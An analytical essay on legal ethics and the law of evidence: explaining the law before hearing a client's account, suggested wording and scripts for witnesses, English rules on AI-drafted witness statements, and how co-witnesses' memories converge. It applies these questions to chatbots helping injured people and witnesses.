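The lawyer in the *Deadwood* scene that opens Opinion 508 goes further than Biegler, because with the "brother in Abilene" he gives McCall a fact as well as a motive. Biegler names only a legal category and leaves Manion to find facts that fit it. The American Bar Association's list of permitted practices does not settle whether Biegler's approach is acceptable, because it does not address whether the law or the witness's account should come first. The Restatement, in a passage quoted by the US District Court for the District of Rhode Island, also allows a lawyer to discuss how the law applies to the events.

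The lecture works because a legal claim or defence often depends on a few facts. Once a client knows what they are, he can see which ones are missing from his story. A dishonest client invents the missing fact, while an honest one searches his memory for it and may turn a vague impression into a definite recollection. Goldman and Winegardner object to a lawyer who covertly leads a witness to "remember" something he would not have remembered without hearing the law.

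A client can learn which story wins even if the lawyer never explains the law. Carlton Fields' *Witness Coaching* repeats an "urban legend" about a defence lawyer who describes a past acquittal to a new client, who then tells the same story.

### Freedman's case for explaining the law

Monroe Freedman, an American law professor, gave the best-known defence of explaining the law before asking for the witness's account. In 1966 he asked whether a lawyer may give legal advice when there is reason to believe it will tempt the client to commit perjury, and he answered yes. *Defending White-Collar Crime*, a review of a book on criminal defence lawyers, reports that his answer provoked "swift and sharp attack". The lecture in which Freedman first gave his views on client perjury led to disbarment proceedings against him. Freedman (2008) recalls in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* that the charges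 were dismissed after four months of hearings and deliberations.

In one of Freedman's examples, a man has killed someone with a penknife and says it was self-defence. His lawyer asks whether he usually carried the knife or took it only that day, and the man asks why it matters. If he took it only that day, a jury may infer that he planned the killing. Freedman thought the lawyer should explain this, even though the client may realise which answer is safer. Without the explanation, the man might say "only that day" without thinking and be wrong, and Freedman saw no ethical duty to trap a client into a hasty answer.

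Freedman also argued that not explaining the law first penalises less educated clients. An accountant accused of fraud may already know that the case depends on his intentions, and he will describe them carefully from the start. A labourer accused of the same offence may not know this and, unless his lawyer tells him, will give his account without knowing what his words will mean in court.

In *Lawyer's Ethics*, a hostile review of Freedman's later book, Meagher objected that Freedman's positions contradicted the American Bar Association's code and standards. That was a serious charge against a practising lawyer, but it doesn't answer the argument about education. Woolley, writing much later in the Hofstra Law Review, considers such questions hard because they arise from conflicts a lawyer cannot resolve, including conflicts between professional duties.

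Many lawyers give some version of the lecture anyway, explaining the law before they hear the client's side. *Preparing Witnesses*, an article by a practitioner, suggests that nearly all lawyers have offered to do this.

### Taking the account first

The Nassau County Bar Association, in New York, considered a lawyer who told a client injured in a car accident, "Before you tell me anything," and then explained what the client had to show to have a case. The lawyer also warned the client that the account must be the truth. The association allowed the practice with qualifications, chiefly that the lawyer must in good faith not believe that he is helping to create false evidence.

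Liisa Renée Salmi, whose 1999 article Goldman and Winegardner discuss, pointed out the weakness in that test. A lawyer who has not yet heard the facts cannot know how the lecture will change the client's account of them, however good his intentions. The remedy is to hear that account first and explain the law afterwards, when the story is already "set".

This order answers much of Freedman's argument, because the client still learns the law, perhaps half an hour later. The lawyer can then go back over the account and ask whether the client left anything out. A later addition may still be true, since people leave out facts when they don't know that they matter. But the lawyer now knows which details the client added after hearing the law, and can look for documents or other witnesses to support them.

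Taking a client's account before explaining the law can preserve an untutored memory, but it does not answer the whole argument for explaining the law first, because some clients already know it. An accountant who knows the law may give a first account that already fits it. Only the labourer, who does not know the law, will have an awkward first version that someone can compare with his later one.

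Goldman and Winegardner also object that requiring the lawyer to hear the whole story first is unrealistic for some clients. When an insurance company is sued for handling a claim in bad faith, its managers will discuss the legal standard and their own decisions with the lawyer in the same conversations, often over many months. Goldman and Winegardner would have the lawyer insist on the truth at the outset and repeatedly afterward, though they concede that warnings will not stop an intelligent, manipulative client from using legal advice to build a better story.

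Their objection is weaker for an accident, where one person can describe a few minutes of events without interruption. Wydick notes that a lawyer sometimes gets only one meeting with a witness. Even then, the lawyer can spend the first part of it listening.

### The Baron & Budd memo

The most notorious real example came from Baron & Budd, a Dallas law firm that represented thousands of people in asbestos lawsuits. A worker had to show which companies' products he had been exposed to, often several decades earlier. According to Overlawyered, a website critical of American litigation, a first-year lawyer from the firm handed papers to the opposing lawyer at a deposition in 1997 without realising that they included a memo for clients, about twenty pages long.

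The memo *Preparing for Your Deposition*, which magazines excerpted after it leaked, begins with some law. It explains that the plaintiff has the burden of proving how he knows the product was the defendant's, and that how well he knows the product names will determine whether the defendant wants to settle. A lawyer could honestly tell a client either of these things.

The memo then tells clients to "maintain" that they never saw warning labels and to be "CONFIDENT that you saw just as much of one brand as the others." A relative should quiz them until they have memorized every listed product. If asked how they can recall so many names, the "best answer" is that they saw the names on the containers and remembered more as they thought about them. The memo also assures them that the defence lawyers have no records of which products were used on a particular job.

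Most of this goes far beyond the lecture, so the memo is poor evidence against explaining the law to clients, but it does show how a legal requirement can put pressure on memory. Ken Treuter, a former temporary employee who looked for supporting witnesses, told the Dallas Observer (*Homefryin' with Fred Baron*) that almost nobody could remember the products without being told what to say. He called his own work "fraudulent". Fred Baron, the firm's founder, said that the firm kept a database of the products used at different workplaces and urged clients to remember the ones it could prove were there. Even if the database was right, such testimony could still misstate what the client remembered.

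Baron called the memo the unauthorised work of one paralegal. His firm also argued that lawyers have a duty to refresh a client's memory and that the memo was privileged. Charles Silver, a law professor hired by the firm to write an affidavit, described the memo as "awkward or clumsy rather than an effort to perpetrate a fraud." In 1998 the Dallas Observer's *Toxic Justice* reported similar coaching claims from other former employees, but none of the twelve former clients the newspaper interviewed thought he had been improperly coached. The firm may have treated them properly, or their memories may have changed without their noticing.

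In February 1998 a Dallas judge, John Marshall, called the memo's "encouragement to fanciful testimony" unmistakable and referred the matter to prosecutors. The grand jury's term ended that summer without any action, and a federal investigation also came to nothing. Trial judges in Austin and San Antonio ruled that privilege did not protect the memo, but appeals courts overturned both rulings. The last company pressing the issue went bankrupt before the dispute reached the Texas Supreme Court. Nobody took sworn testimony about the memo from the paralegal or the clients who supposedly used it.

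Marshall lost his seat in the 2000 primary election, after Baron urged other trial lawyers to fund a campaign against him. An asbestos company sued Baron & Budd for racketeering in 2001, citing the memo among its many allegations. In 2016, a journalist asked a court to unseal a 1997 deposition about the memo by Russell Budd, one of the firm's partners. Midpage's *Biederman v. Brown* (2018) reports that a Texas appeal court upheld the dismissal of that request two years later because the trial court no longer had jurisdiction over the old case.

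### A fall on the stairs

A chatbot can give the lecture without anyone intending it. When someone asks about a possible claim, the chatbot will usually list what they have to prove, because the question seems to call for it. Most people would consider this a good answer.

Suppose a tenant falls on the shared stairs of his building because the edge of a step is loose. He asks a chatbot whether he can sue. It replies that he will generally need to show that the step was dangerous, that it caused his injury, and that the landlord had notice of the defect, meaning the landlord knew or should have known about it in time to fix it. This fairly summarizes the law in many US states.

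The tenant had not thought about notice. He now recalls talking to the building manager in March, mostly about a broken light, and wonders whether he mentioned the stairs. By the evening he is fairly sure he did. He opens a new conversation and types, "I complained about the loose step in March and they ignored it. Do I have a case?" The chatbot tells him his position is much stronger.

The tenant may have invented the complaint, may sincerely remember something that never happened, or may have made a real complaint that seemed unimportant until he learned about notice. Freedman's argument is meant to cover the last case. The chatbot cannot distinguish between the three, and the tenant may not be able to either.

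Gair Gair's *The Ethics of Trial Practice* (2020) uses the example of a woman who fell on the stairs of an apartment building, but is unsure which step it was or why she fell, to raise the question of how far a lawyer should explore facts that might support her claim. A lawyer who hears a more favorable version the next day will notice the change and have to decide whether to believe it, but a chatbot in a new conversation may have only the second version. A tenant can also ask a chatbot what would happen if he had complained by text, or a month earlier, and compare the answers before settling on what he remembers.

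Suppose instead that the chatbot first asks him to describe the fall and any earlier dealings he had with the landlord about the building. Asking about earlier dealings is specific enough to bring out a real complaint without revealing that one would help him. If he mentions the March conversation now, before learning why it matters, his account is more believable. Hearing the law first can therefore help a dishonest tenant but also hurt an honest one, because a true complaint first mentioned after the explanation looks invented.

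The explanation could also be less suggestive if it included other ways a landlord may have had notice, such as a complaint from another tenant or a step that had been loose for so long that any reasonable inspection would have found it. A tenant who knows this has less reason to remember a complaint of his own, and can photograph the step or talk to his neighbours.

### Can a general assistant wait for the account?

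A general assistant would work badly if it always required a user's account before explaining the law. Many people who ask what a tenant must prove are students, landlords or worried relatives, and have no account to give. Others have already read the answer on a legal website. The rule would inconvenience all of them, and a liar could get past it by typing in any story. It would also push people to write down private details before they know whether they have a claim.

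Refusing to explain the law would be especially hard on people without lawyers, who may have no other convenient way to learn it. Freedman's point about education applies strongly to them, since a tenant without a lawyer may face a landlord whose lawyer already knows what "notice" means.

Asking for the account before explaining the law is much easier to defend as a habit. When somebody describes their own accident or says they are going to testify, the assistant can suggest that they write down what they remember before it explains what the case depends on. It can give the reason, and the person can decline. Some legal information need not wait. The tenant can't work out from a filing deadline which version of the fall would win, and he may lose his claim if he learns the deadline too late.

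### A party and a witness with no stake

Flowers (2011), a former prosecutor writing about criminal trials, proposed that prosecutors and defence lawyers should not discuss the law with a witness before obtaining her complete statement, and should not use the law to influence her testimony afterwards. The restriction on defence lawyers would not cover the defendant, who is entitled to more information about the case and the legal options than an ordinary witness is.

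The same distinction makes sense in civil cases. The tenant has to decide whether to sue, what to claim and whether to accept an offer, and he can't do any of this sensibly without knowing the law. He also has an obvious reason to improve his story, and the court will take that reason into account.

The shop worker has no such decision to make. She can describe the traffic light without knowing what the cyclist must prove, and learning that his case may depend on a red light wouldn't help her but could lead her to remember one. She has less motive to lie than the tenant, so the greater danger is that what she learns will change her memory. That could also do more harm in her case, because a court is more likely to believe her than the tenant.

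An assistant can tell her straight away what the oath means or whether she has to attend. If she asks what the cyclist has to prove, it should encourage her to write her own account first. But if her shop had left a crate in the road and the cyclist swerved around it, she might need advice about her own liability before describing the crash to anyone. Her position would then be much closer to the tenant's.

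## When do suggested words stop being the witness's own?

Suggested words stop being the witness's own when they change what she claims to know or how sure she claims to be. American lawyers may suggest wording up to roughly that point. The English rules for written trial statements are stricter. Under them, even some rewording that doesn't change the meaning is objectionable.

### Why American lawyers may suggest words

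Many honest people explain themselves badly. The shop worker might say "it just went and he was down" and mean that the van hit the cyclist. A lawyer who helps her say that clearly makes her evidence more useful without altering it. Section 116 of the Restatement therefore lets lawyers suggest clearer words, as long as they don't help a witness testify falsely about a material fact.

The District of Columbia's bar gave broader permission in its Opinion 79, issued in December 1979. As the D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 234* quotes it, a lawyer "may properly suggest language as well as the substance of testimony", as long as the lawyer does not help prepare testimony that he or she "knows, or ought to know, is false or misleading".

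Opinion 79 allows lawyers to suggest the *substance* of testimony only under a demanding condition. "Ought to know" covers a lawyer who carelessly failed to notice a problem, and "misleading" covers a sentence that is literally true but leaves the wrong impression. If the shop worker only thinks the light was red, saying "The light was red" could mislead a jury about her memory even if the light was red. The opinion interprets a code that applied until 1991, but the D.C. Bar tells lawyers that its older opinions still provide some valid guidance.

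Help with wording is also improper when the story is false. Opinion 234, from 1993, concerned a defendant who had swapped clothes with somebody in jail and wanted to use the new outfit to argue that the police had the wrong man. His lawyer had written down what he wore at his first hearing, and the defendant admitted the swap. Under the District's unusual rules, a lawyer who could neither dissuade such a client nor withdraw could let him tell the false part of his story without asking him questions, but could not help him prepare it.

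Washington Lawyer (2014), the D.C. Bar's magazine, applies Opinion 79 to a hypothetical eyewitness, Ellen, who had a perfect view of a car crash and credits the planets for her excellent memory of it. The column concludes that the injured driver's lawyer may ask Ellen to leave astrology out of her testimony. The lawyer may also give her words for answering hostile questions about it, because her evidence is based on what she saw.

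That example is less harmless than it looks. Ellen said the details were easy to remember because they matched what the stars had led her to expect, and expectations can shape memory. If the shop worker said she remembered a red light because "van drivers always jump that one", dropping the remark would make her more convincing, but it would also hide a good reason to doubt her.

### The banker who would not sign

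The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Resolution Trust Corp. v. Bright* (1993) shows how hard an American lawyer may press a witness. The Resolution Trust Corporation, a federal agency that dealt with failed savings banks, was preparing to sue two former directors of a Dallas bank. Its lawyers, Peter Lovato and Thomas Graber, interviewed Barbara Erhart, a former senior vice-president, about who had approved certain figures in a report to regulators. They then drafted an affidavit for her to sign.

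The draft included statements Erhart had never made. Graber told her so and asked her to read it "very carefully". She corrected it, and the lawyers asked her to reword some of the corrections so that the two directors appeared more directly involved. They showed her other evidence, challenged her assumptions and asked whether she was now convinced. She wasn't, and she refused to swear to things she did not personally know. She signed only after the lawyers had made her changes.

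The trial judge decided that Lovato and Graber had tried to "manufacture" evidence. He barred both from practising before him and ordered their firm to pay $110,000 towards the other side's legal fees. The appeal judges reversed these sanctions. They distinguished asking a witness to swear to facts the lawyer knows are false from trying to persuade her, "even aggressively", that her first version is incomplete or inaccurate. The trial judge had not found that the added statements were false, and the lawyers appeared to have some factual basis for them. The lawyers had also pointed the additions out to Erhart instead of hoping she would miss them.

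Erhart first told the directors' lawyers that Lovato was "almost like browbeating me" at the meeting, but later testified that he and Graber were only doing their job.

The decision depended a lot on the kind of witness Erhart was. She had been a senior banker, knew that the lawyers represented one side, and was in contact with lawyers for the other. The shop worker might have signed the first draft to get home. The openness that the judges pointed to would protect her too, and their point applies well to AI. If a system returns a polished paragraph without marking what it added, she gets no equivalent of Graber's warning.

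### Telling a witness which words to avoid

In *United States v. Welton*, a 2009 California case, a federal judge was stricter about a much smaller intervention. Richeson's *Ethical Limits on Preparing a Witness for Deposition or Trial* describes an FBI agent who was about to testify at a hearing on whether to exclude a confession. She had talked to the suspect before reading him his rights, and a prosecutor advised her not to describe that conversation as "softening him up".

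The judge wrote that directing a witness to use or avoid particular words was "unacceptable conduct, particularly for a prosecutor", but did not dismiss the charges and found no evidence that the advice had led the agent to testify falsely. The agent could have described the conversation accurately without saying "softening him up", but the court would have learned less, because the phrase reveals what she was trying to do.

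*Welton* and *Bright* conflict less than they seem to. The judge in *Welton* disapproved of the advice but did not think it justified ending the prosecution. The judges in *Bright* decided the lawyers did not deserve punishment, which is different from recommending their methods. Both cases fit Richeson's conclusion that lawyers may suggest clearer words but may well be acting improperly when they direct a witness to use or avoid particular ones. Joseph Piorkowski, whom the US District Court for the District of Rhode Island quotes in its training slides, urged lawyers in 1987 to use "the utmost caution" even when recommending a change of wording.

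### Question-and-answer scripts

A script goes further than a suggested word because it gives the witness whole answers to learn. Prosecutors in Chicago accused Beau Brindley, a defence lawyer, of scripting false answers and telling clients and witnesses to memorise them. In August 2015 Judge Harry Leinenweber acquitted him of all 19 counts. The judge explained that prosecutors had not proved Brindley knew the answers were false, CBS News reported. According to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2015), he also acquitted Brindley's colleague Michael Thompson, and said the law bars lawyers only from presenting testimony they know is false.

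Leinenweber called the use of such scripts "not the least bit improper". According to KSL's *US judge acquits Chicago lawyer of coaching clients to lie*, he had used them himself as a lawyer to keep clients' accounts from varying widely over months of preparation.

That can help a truthful client, whom an opponent might otherwise attack over trivial differences. But if the shop worker says "red" in March and "I'm not sure" in June, the change is evidence of how well she remembers the light. A script that keeps her saying "red" hides evidence the court needs, because it makes her more consistent without improving her memory.

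The disciplinary case against Brooke Halsey, the California prosecutor whose "programming" of a witness the American Bar Association condemns, ended differently. Richeson explains that Halsey's murder case depended on a pathologist who had lost a previous job over inadequate work and had a poor courtroom manner. A speech pathologist met with him 40 times before the trial. The sessions were supposed to improve his delivery, but they came to include answers for direct and cross-examination and ways to gloss over his employment history. Halsey gave the pathologist written answers about his career, and he also received audio tapes of likely questions with prepared replies.

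Richeson found nothing in the decision suggesting that Halsey had told the pathologist to lie, but Halsey apparently had not confirmed that some of the answers were true. The disciplinary judge recommended a three-year suspension, subject to approval by the state's supreme court. The Press Democrat's *3-year suspension for coaching witness urged* reports that the findings mainly concerned withholding evidence from the defence and repeatedly lying to the trial judge. The case is therefore weak evidence that a lawyer would lose his licence for scripting alone.

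Leinenweber was deciding whether prosecutors had proved crimes beyond reasonable doubt, and a lawyer can prepare a witness improperly without committing a crime. His verdict therefore does not settle how far a lawyer may script truthful testimony, which the American Bar Association still treats as an open question.

Halsey's failure to check the answers is the more useful warning for anyone using AI. A chatbot can write a script in seconds, as one apparently did for C in *R v FGD*, but it can usually check the answers only against what the witness typed.

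### Five ways to rewrite "I think it was red"

Suppose the shop worker types "i think it was red" and asks an AI system to improve it. The rewrites below go from least to most intrusive.

| Rewrite | What changes |
|---|---|
| "I think it was red." | Only the capital letter and the full stop |
| "I think the traffic light was red." | Clarity: "it" now has a name, which is right if she meant the traffic light |
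| "The traffic light was red, I think." | Emphasis: the colour comes first and her doubt sounds like an afterthought |
| "The traffic light was red when the van went through." | Certainty and fact: her doubt has gone, and the sentence now says when the light was red |
| "It was definitely red." | Certainty: she now claims to be sure |

Adding "traffic light" is the sort of help American lawyers are allowed to give. It can still misstate the witness's account, since a junction has several lights and she might have meant the one facing the cyclist. Asking "Which light do you mean?" before rewriting avoids the problem.

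Moving "I think" to the end is harder to judge. The witness still expresses doubt, and an American lawyer could probably suggest it without breaking a rule. But the change only makes her more persuasive, not clearer or more accurate, so an AI system has no good reason to offer it.

"When the van went through" may be more dangerous than "definitely", although it looks milder. The witness would probably notice that she had never said "definitely", but she might miss the new detail about timing, and the case could depend on whether the light changed before or after the van crossed the line. A lawyer who had heard her say "I think" and then offered her a sentence containing either phrase would be inviting false testimony about her memory.

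Some people say "I think" out of politeness, even when they are sure. The lawyer or the system can ask the witness once, neutrally, how sure she is. If she replies that she was looking straight at the light, then "The traffic light was red" is a fair version of her evidence. If she replies, "Fairly sure, but I was serving someone," that answer gives the court more information than any of the five rewrites and should go in unchanged.

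Rewriting can also weaken evidence. The van driver's lawyer would prefer "I couldn't really say what colour it was", which replaces the witness's stated belief about the colour with a claim to have none, much as the lawyer in Wydick's example did with statement Z.

An AI system cannot tell whether the traffic light was red, but it can compare the witness's sentence with its own rewrite, because both are in the same conversation. If the rewrite drops an "I think" or adds a detail about timing, the system can notice the change and ask her about it.

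### The English own-words rule

An American jury hears the shop worker answer her own side's open questions in her own words, but an English civil court usually gets her signed statement instead. If somebody has removed "I think" from the statement, the court may never hear those words unless the opposing lawyer asks how sure she is.

The general rule is that a statement should be in the witness's own words, if practicable, but someone else may write it. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the English civil courts, considers that lawyers comply when they transcribe what a witness tells them, as they commonly do. Practice Direction 57AC, for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, lets a lawyer take "primary responsibility for drafting", but the content must come from the notes or other record of what the witness said and not go beyond it.

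Under that test, a lawyer could write "the traffic light" if the notes showed that the witness meant that. The lawyer would have to remove "when the van went through" unless it was in the notes.

None of these rules mentions generative AI. The *White Book*, a standard commentary on English civil procedure, concludes that the rules seem to prevent the use of AI at least where it suggests "any substantive content" for a statement.

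### A declaration that AI did not write the evidence

The Civil Justice Council agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on AI and court documents. The group's interim report appeared on 17 February 2026, according to the project's web page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The group proposed that lawyers who help prepare a trial witness statement should declare that AI did not generate its content. The proposed wording expressly covers "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" what the witness said. The declaration would apply in the ordinary civil courts as well as the business courts, so it would apply to the cyclist's claim.

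The group did not want a similar declaration for written arguments or for the documents that set out each side's case, as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. This distinction makes sense because a lawyer can take responsibility for an argument, wherever the sentences came from, but not for what the shop worker remembers.

"Rephrasing" would cover both "I think the traffic light was red" and "It was definitely red", and the lawyer could not sign the declaration if AI had produced either. The group is less clear about simple corrections. In one passage it treats fixing spelling or grammar as an administrative use that raises no concern, but in another it writes that using AI to improve a statement's grammar, or to express the witness's point better, appears to go beyond what Practice Direction 57AC permits.

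The final report has since appeared. In it, Carolino describes a declaration by the witness about whether AI generated or influenced the substance of the statement.

A witness's declaration can cover more than a lawyer's. If the shop worker spent the evening after the crash going over her memory with a chatbot, she knows about it, but the lawyer who drafts her statement months later may not. The word "substance" also seems to allow more than "rephrasing" does, so adding the words "traffic light" would probably be acceptable.

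The new wording relies on the witness to recognise that something influenced her, so she may sign honestly even if her memory is contaminated. Asking her a factual question as well would help, such as whether she discussed the accident with an AI system before signing. She can answer that without judging the effect on her memory. The recommendation will not bind anyone until the court rules change.

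New South Wales has gone further by restricting the use of AI directly, whereas the English proposal would rely on a declaration to discourage it. According to the Civil Justice Council's summary, the state's Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23 sets out when people should not use AI to prepare affidavits and witness statements, and each of these documents must state that AI did not generate its content. In exceptional cases, a party may ask the court's permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit if it explains the proposed use in detail.

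### Lawyers polish statements too

English lawyers were rewriting witnesses' sentences long before generative AI existed, and the proposed declarations would not stop them. If the cyclist's solicitor changes "I think it was red" to "The light was red", the change misleads the court as badly as if a chatbot had made it.

In the business courts, solicitors must already certify how a statement was prepared, but the rules don't require this in an ordinary road accident claim. Under the February proposal, the solicitor in such a case would, oddly, have had to declare that AI did not strengthen the shop worker's evidence, while saying nothing about having strengthened it by hand.

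There are reasons to worry more about AI than about a solicitor, who has usually spoken to the witness, owes duties to the court and can be disciplined for breaching them. An AI system can also rephrase every sentence in twenty statements in a few minutes, and the result may read so smoothly that nobody checks it against the notes. These reasons justify a specific rule about AI, but not a weaker rule for lawyers. A better declaration would state that no person or tool had made the witness sound more or less certain than she was.

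Keeping a record of her original words would do more good than either declaration. The working group partly recognised this when it noted that AI-drafted statements could mislead unless someone is required to keep the notes or recording of the interview. The same is true of statements that lawyers draft themselves. With a record of the first interview, a judge could compare it with the final text and see whether anyone had removed "I think".

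A rule about tools may also become harder to follow. The group observed that software makers are building AI into ordinary legal products, so it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it. A solicitor might sign the declaration without realising that the word processor had suggested the phrase "clearly visible". Comparing the statement with the interview would catch that change too.

### Witnesses who need help with language

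Keeping to a witness's own words is harder when they have to be translated. Suppose the shop worker's first language is Polish and she says, "Chyba było czerwone." *Chyba* can mean "I think" or "probably", so this could become "I think it was red" or "It was probably red", which an English speaker may hear as different degrees of confidence. Any translator, human or machine, has to choose one.

English courts require a foreign-language statement to be translated, and the translator must certify that the translation is accurate. The Civil Justice Council asked whether a human translator who signs that certificate should be free to use AI. It also asked whether parties should be able to rely on publicly available machine translation if they name the tool, so that the other side can check the result. The Council did not want to discourage people without lawyers, who may be unable to pay for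 a translator.

Machine translation carries less risk than an AI rewrite in English, as long as the original is kept. Anyone who doubts that "probably" is the right translation of a witness's *chyba* can ask a Polish speaker. But if an AI system turns her rough English into fluent English and nobody keeps the rough version, nobody can check the rewrite against her own words.

Disability raises a similar difficulty. The working group did not want to regulate transcription or accessibility software that does not generate substantive content. That exclusion would cover a witness with dyslexia who dictates her statement. It may not cover someone who has lost most of her speech after a stroke and communicates by choosing from sentences that her software predicts. The software gives her a way to testify, but it also proposes the content. If it offers "The light was red" and not "I think the light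 was red", she may accept it because correcting it takes too much effort.

A complete ban could keep such a witness out of court, and the words "if practicable" in the general rule leave room to accommodate her. The working group also asked for views on a rule that would let parties apply to the court for permission to use AI. That would suit her case well, because the judge could approve the software before she makes her statement and require a record of the sentences it offered and the ones she chose.

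Most witnesses who struggle with writing need much less than this. The shop worker can dictate her account to transcription software, then listen to somebody read it back and correct anything that isn't what she meant.

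## May AI compare the accounts of several witnesses?

A lawyer may use AI to find where witnesses contradict each other, but may not then tell the witnesses what to say so that their accounts agree. The comparison can show a lawyer which questions still need asking, but it matters who sees it, because a witness who reads it learns what the other witnesses remember.

Suppose three people saw the van hit the cyclist, and the cyclist's lawyer has interviewed each of them alone. The shop worker thinks the light was red but isn't sure. The bus passenger is certain it was red. A pedestrian waiting to cross says it was amber.

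### What the disagreement is worth

The pedestrian's account may explain the crash, even though it seems to be a problem for the cyclist. The pedestrian may have been watching the van approach, while the other two looked up when they heard the impact. All three could be right if the van crossed the line on amber and the light turned red a moment later. If the lawyer talks the pedestrian into saying "red", the court loses its only evidence of what the van driver saw at the line.

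Now suppose all three are describing the same moment, so at least one is mistaken. The court still needs to know that they disagree, because it affects the strength of the evidence. Assume that the court starts with even odds that the light was red, and that each witness has an independent four-in-five chance of remembering correctly. If one witness says "red", the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of red. If all three say it, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two say "red" and the third says it wasn't, the odds are only 4 to 1, because the third witness cancels out one of the others.

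A lawyer who persuades the third witness to agree therefore presents evidence that appears to favor the shared account by 64 to 1 when it really favors it by only 4 to 1. Real witnesses are not equally reliable and courts don't calculate this way, but agreement obtained by persuasion misleads them for the same reason.

### Why honest witnesses converge

Witnesses can come to agree without anyone lying. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each containing details that the other lacked. Some pairs discussed the crime before taking a recall test individually, while others were not allowed to. Of the people who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail that they had picked up from the discussion and had not seen. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

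Later experiments found similar effects. *The intoxicated co-witness* (Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues, 2021) tested sober and drunk pairs and found that discussion made people more likely to recall misleading details. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues, 2024) moved the discussion online and used films that differed in details such as whether a thief's cap was red or black.

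*When Eyewitnesses Talk*, a review of this research by Wright, Memon and colleagues, gives three reasons why a witness may repeat someone else's mistake. She may not want to disagree, may decide the other person is probably right, or may come to remember seeing something she only heard about. Questioning her alone helps with the first reason but not the other two. In one experiment the review describes, people marked which details they had got from their partner. They attributed about half of the borrowed details to the partner and half to the original event.

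People tend to defer to whoever sounds more confident. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Two of them first thought he had come alone. The third was more confident and remembered an accomplice, and after talking to this employee, the other two came to believe there had been one. The FBI now thinks this man was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day. In the road accident case, the bus passenger is more confident than the shop worker, so the shop worker would probably move towards her version.

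Knowing that a case is serious may not protect a witness from adopting someone else's mistake. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants believed that the police and courts would use the results. These participants were less likely to accept a partner's wrong answer when the task was easy, but more likely to when it was difficult. Remembering the colour of a light glimpsed from a shop till is closer to the difficult task.

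One witness's account can affect another's memory even if the two never meet. In *The effects of alcohol and co-witness information on memory reports*, Bartlett, Albery and colleagues (2022) showed 67 people in pubs a crime video and then a recorded witness statement that mixed true and false details. The true details could help their recall, and the false ones could harm it. *Blame Conformity*, a memory study, points out that a third party such as a police officer can carry information from one witness to another. An AI system could do the same.

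Witnesses who talk to each other can also correct mistakes. In *Recounting a Common Experience*, Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018) had 75 pairs of strangers watch the same 70-second film and interviewed everyone three times. Pairs who gave their second interview together made fewer errors than pairs whose members were always interviewed separately, and reported as many correct details across the first two interviews. The partners corrected more mistakes than they spread, perhaps because the researchers had not shown them different versions of the film. Vredeveldt and van Koppen recommend interviewing witnesses separately before interviewing them together.

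That could be good advice for police looking for a suspect. But a trial court has to know how many people independently remember a red light, and a joint interview makes that harder to find out, even if it makes the joint account more accurate.

### How courts keep accounts apart

American courts use sequestration orders to keep witnesses' accounts independent. Under Rule 615 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a judge must exclude witnesses from the courtroom if a party asks, and may do so without a request. The Supreme Court said in *Geders* that exclusion restrains witnesses from tailoring their testimony to that of earlier witnesses and helps expose testimony that is "less than candid" (quoted in *§ 19.01 Introduction*, a textbook chapter on the rule).

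The rule exempts four kinds of people:

- a party who is an individual, such as the cyclist or the van driver
- one designated officer or employee of a party that is not an individual, such as a delivery company that owns the van
- anyone whose presence a party shows to be essential to its case, which often includes an expert
- anyone whom a statute allows to be present.

The shop worker fits none of these, so she has to wait outside. The cyclist may listen to every other witness before he testifies, although he has far more reason than she does to adjust his story.

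Until December 2023, the text of the rule covered only the courtroom, and judges disagreed about whether an order also stopped a witness from reading the transcript at home. Under the amended rule, a basic order only keeps witnesses out of the room, but the judge may add orders that forbid anyone to disclose trial testimony to them and forbid them to seek it out. According to the official committee note, reprinted in *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023), reading a transcript can shape testimony as easily as sitting in court can, and the old wording did not give people fair notice of what a vague order prohibited.

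When Arizona considered copying the change, a commenter on the Arizona Court Rules Forum (2023) objected that it would weaken ordinary orders, because a judge who forgets the extra step would leave witnesses free to read the testimony. The Vermont Judiciary adopted a similar amendment in 2026 but requires any additional order to specify which witnesses it covers and what nobody may disclose to them. A judge writing such an order could explicitly mention AI summaries, because a witness who asks a chatbot what the others said in court that day is seeking out their testimony, even if she never opens a transcript.

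Rule 615 concerns only trial testimony, so it does not stop the shop worker from reading the pedestrian's written statement months before the trial. It also does not settle what lawyers may tell witnesses. The committee left judges to decide case by case whether to restrict a lawyer who is preparing a witness, partly because a restriction could interfere with a defendant's right to effective legal help. In a 1979 Vermont case that the American Bar Association cites, the court held that an order excluding witnesses from the courtroom did not stop lawyers from conferring with them.

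The English rule applies earlier and doesn't require a court order. The Court of Appeal repeated in *R v FGD* that nobody should disclose one witness's statement to another, although the Bar Council lets barristers mention conflicting evidence. The cyclist's barrister could therefore tell the shop worker that somebody else remembers an amber light, but should not show her the pedestrian's statement or an AI summary of it.

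### The emails in the Moussaoui trial

In 2006, a government lawyer nearly ruined a death penalty case by breaking a sequestration order. Zacarias Moussaoui had pleaded guilty to conspiring with al-Qaeda, and a jury had to choose between death and life in prison. Prosecutors argued that the government could have stopped the September 11 attacks if Moussaoui had told the FBI what he knew when agents arrested him in August 2001. Witnesses from the Federal Aviation Administration made up about half of the prosecution's case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Curbs Terror Trial*.

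Judge Leonie Brinkema had ordered witnesses not to read trial transcripts or follow news coverage of the trial. Carla Martin, a Transportation Security Administration lawyer who liaised between the prosecutors and the aviation witnesses, sent transcripts to seven of them. CBS News' *Compromise On Moussaoui Witnesses* reports that she also coached them on how to deflect the defence's attacks. In one email quoted by CBS News, she wrote, "Today the FBI got tripped up on the stand." The witnesses later said Martin had not told them about the order until prosecutors discovered what she had done.

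At a hearing, the witnesses said the emails would not have changed their testimony, and a prosecutor called them "rock-solid". But one witness had replied to Martin, "I need to be careful in what I say." Brinkema said she could not know how badly the emails had affected the witnesses, and she barred all the aviation evidence. The memory research supports her caution, because people often can't tell which details they got from someone else.

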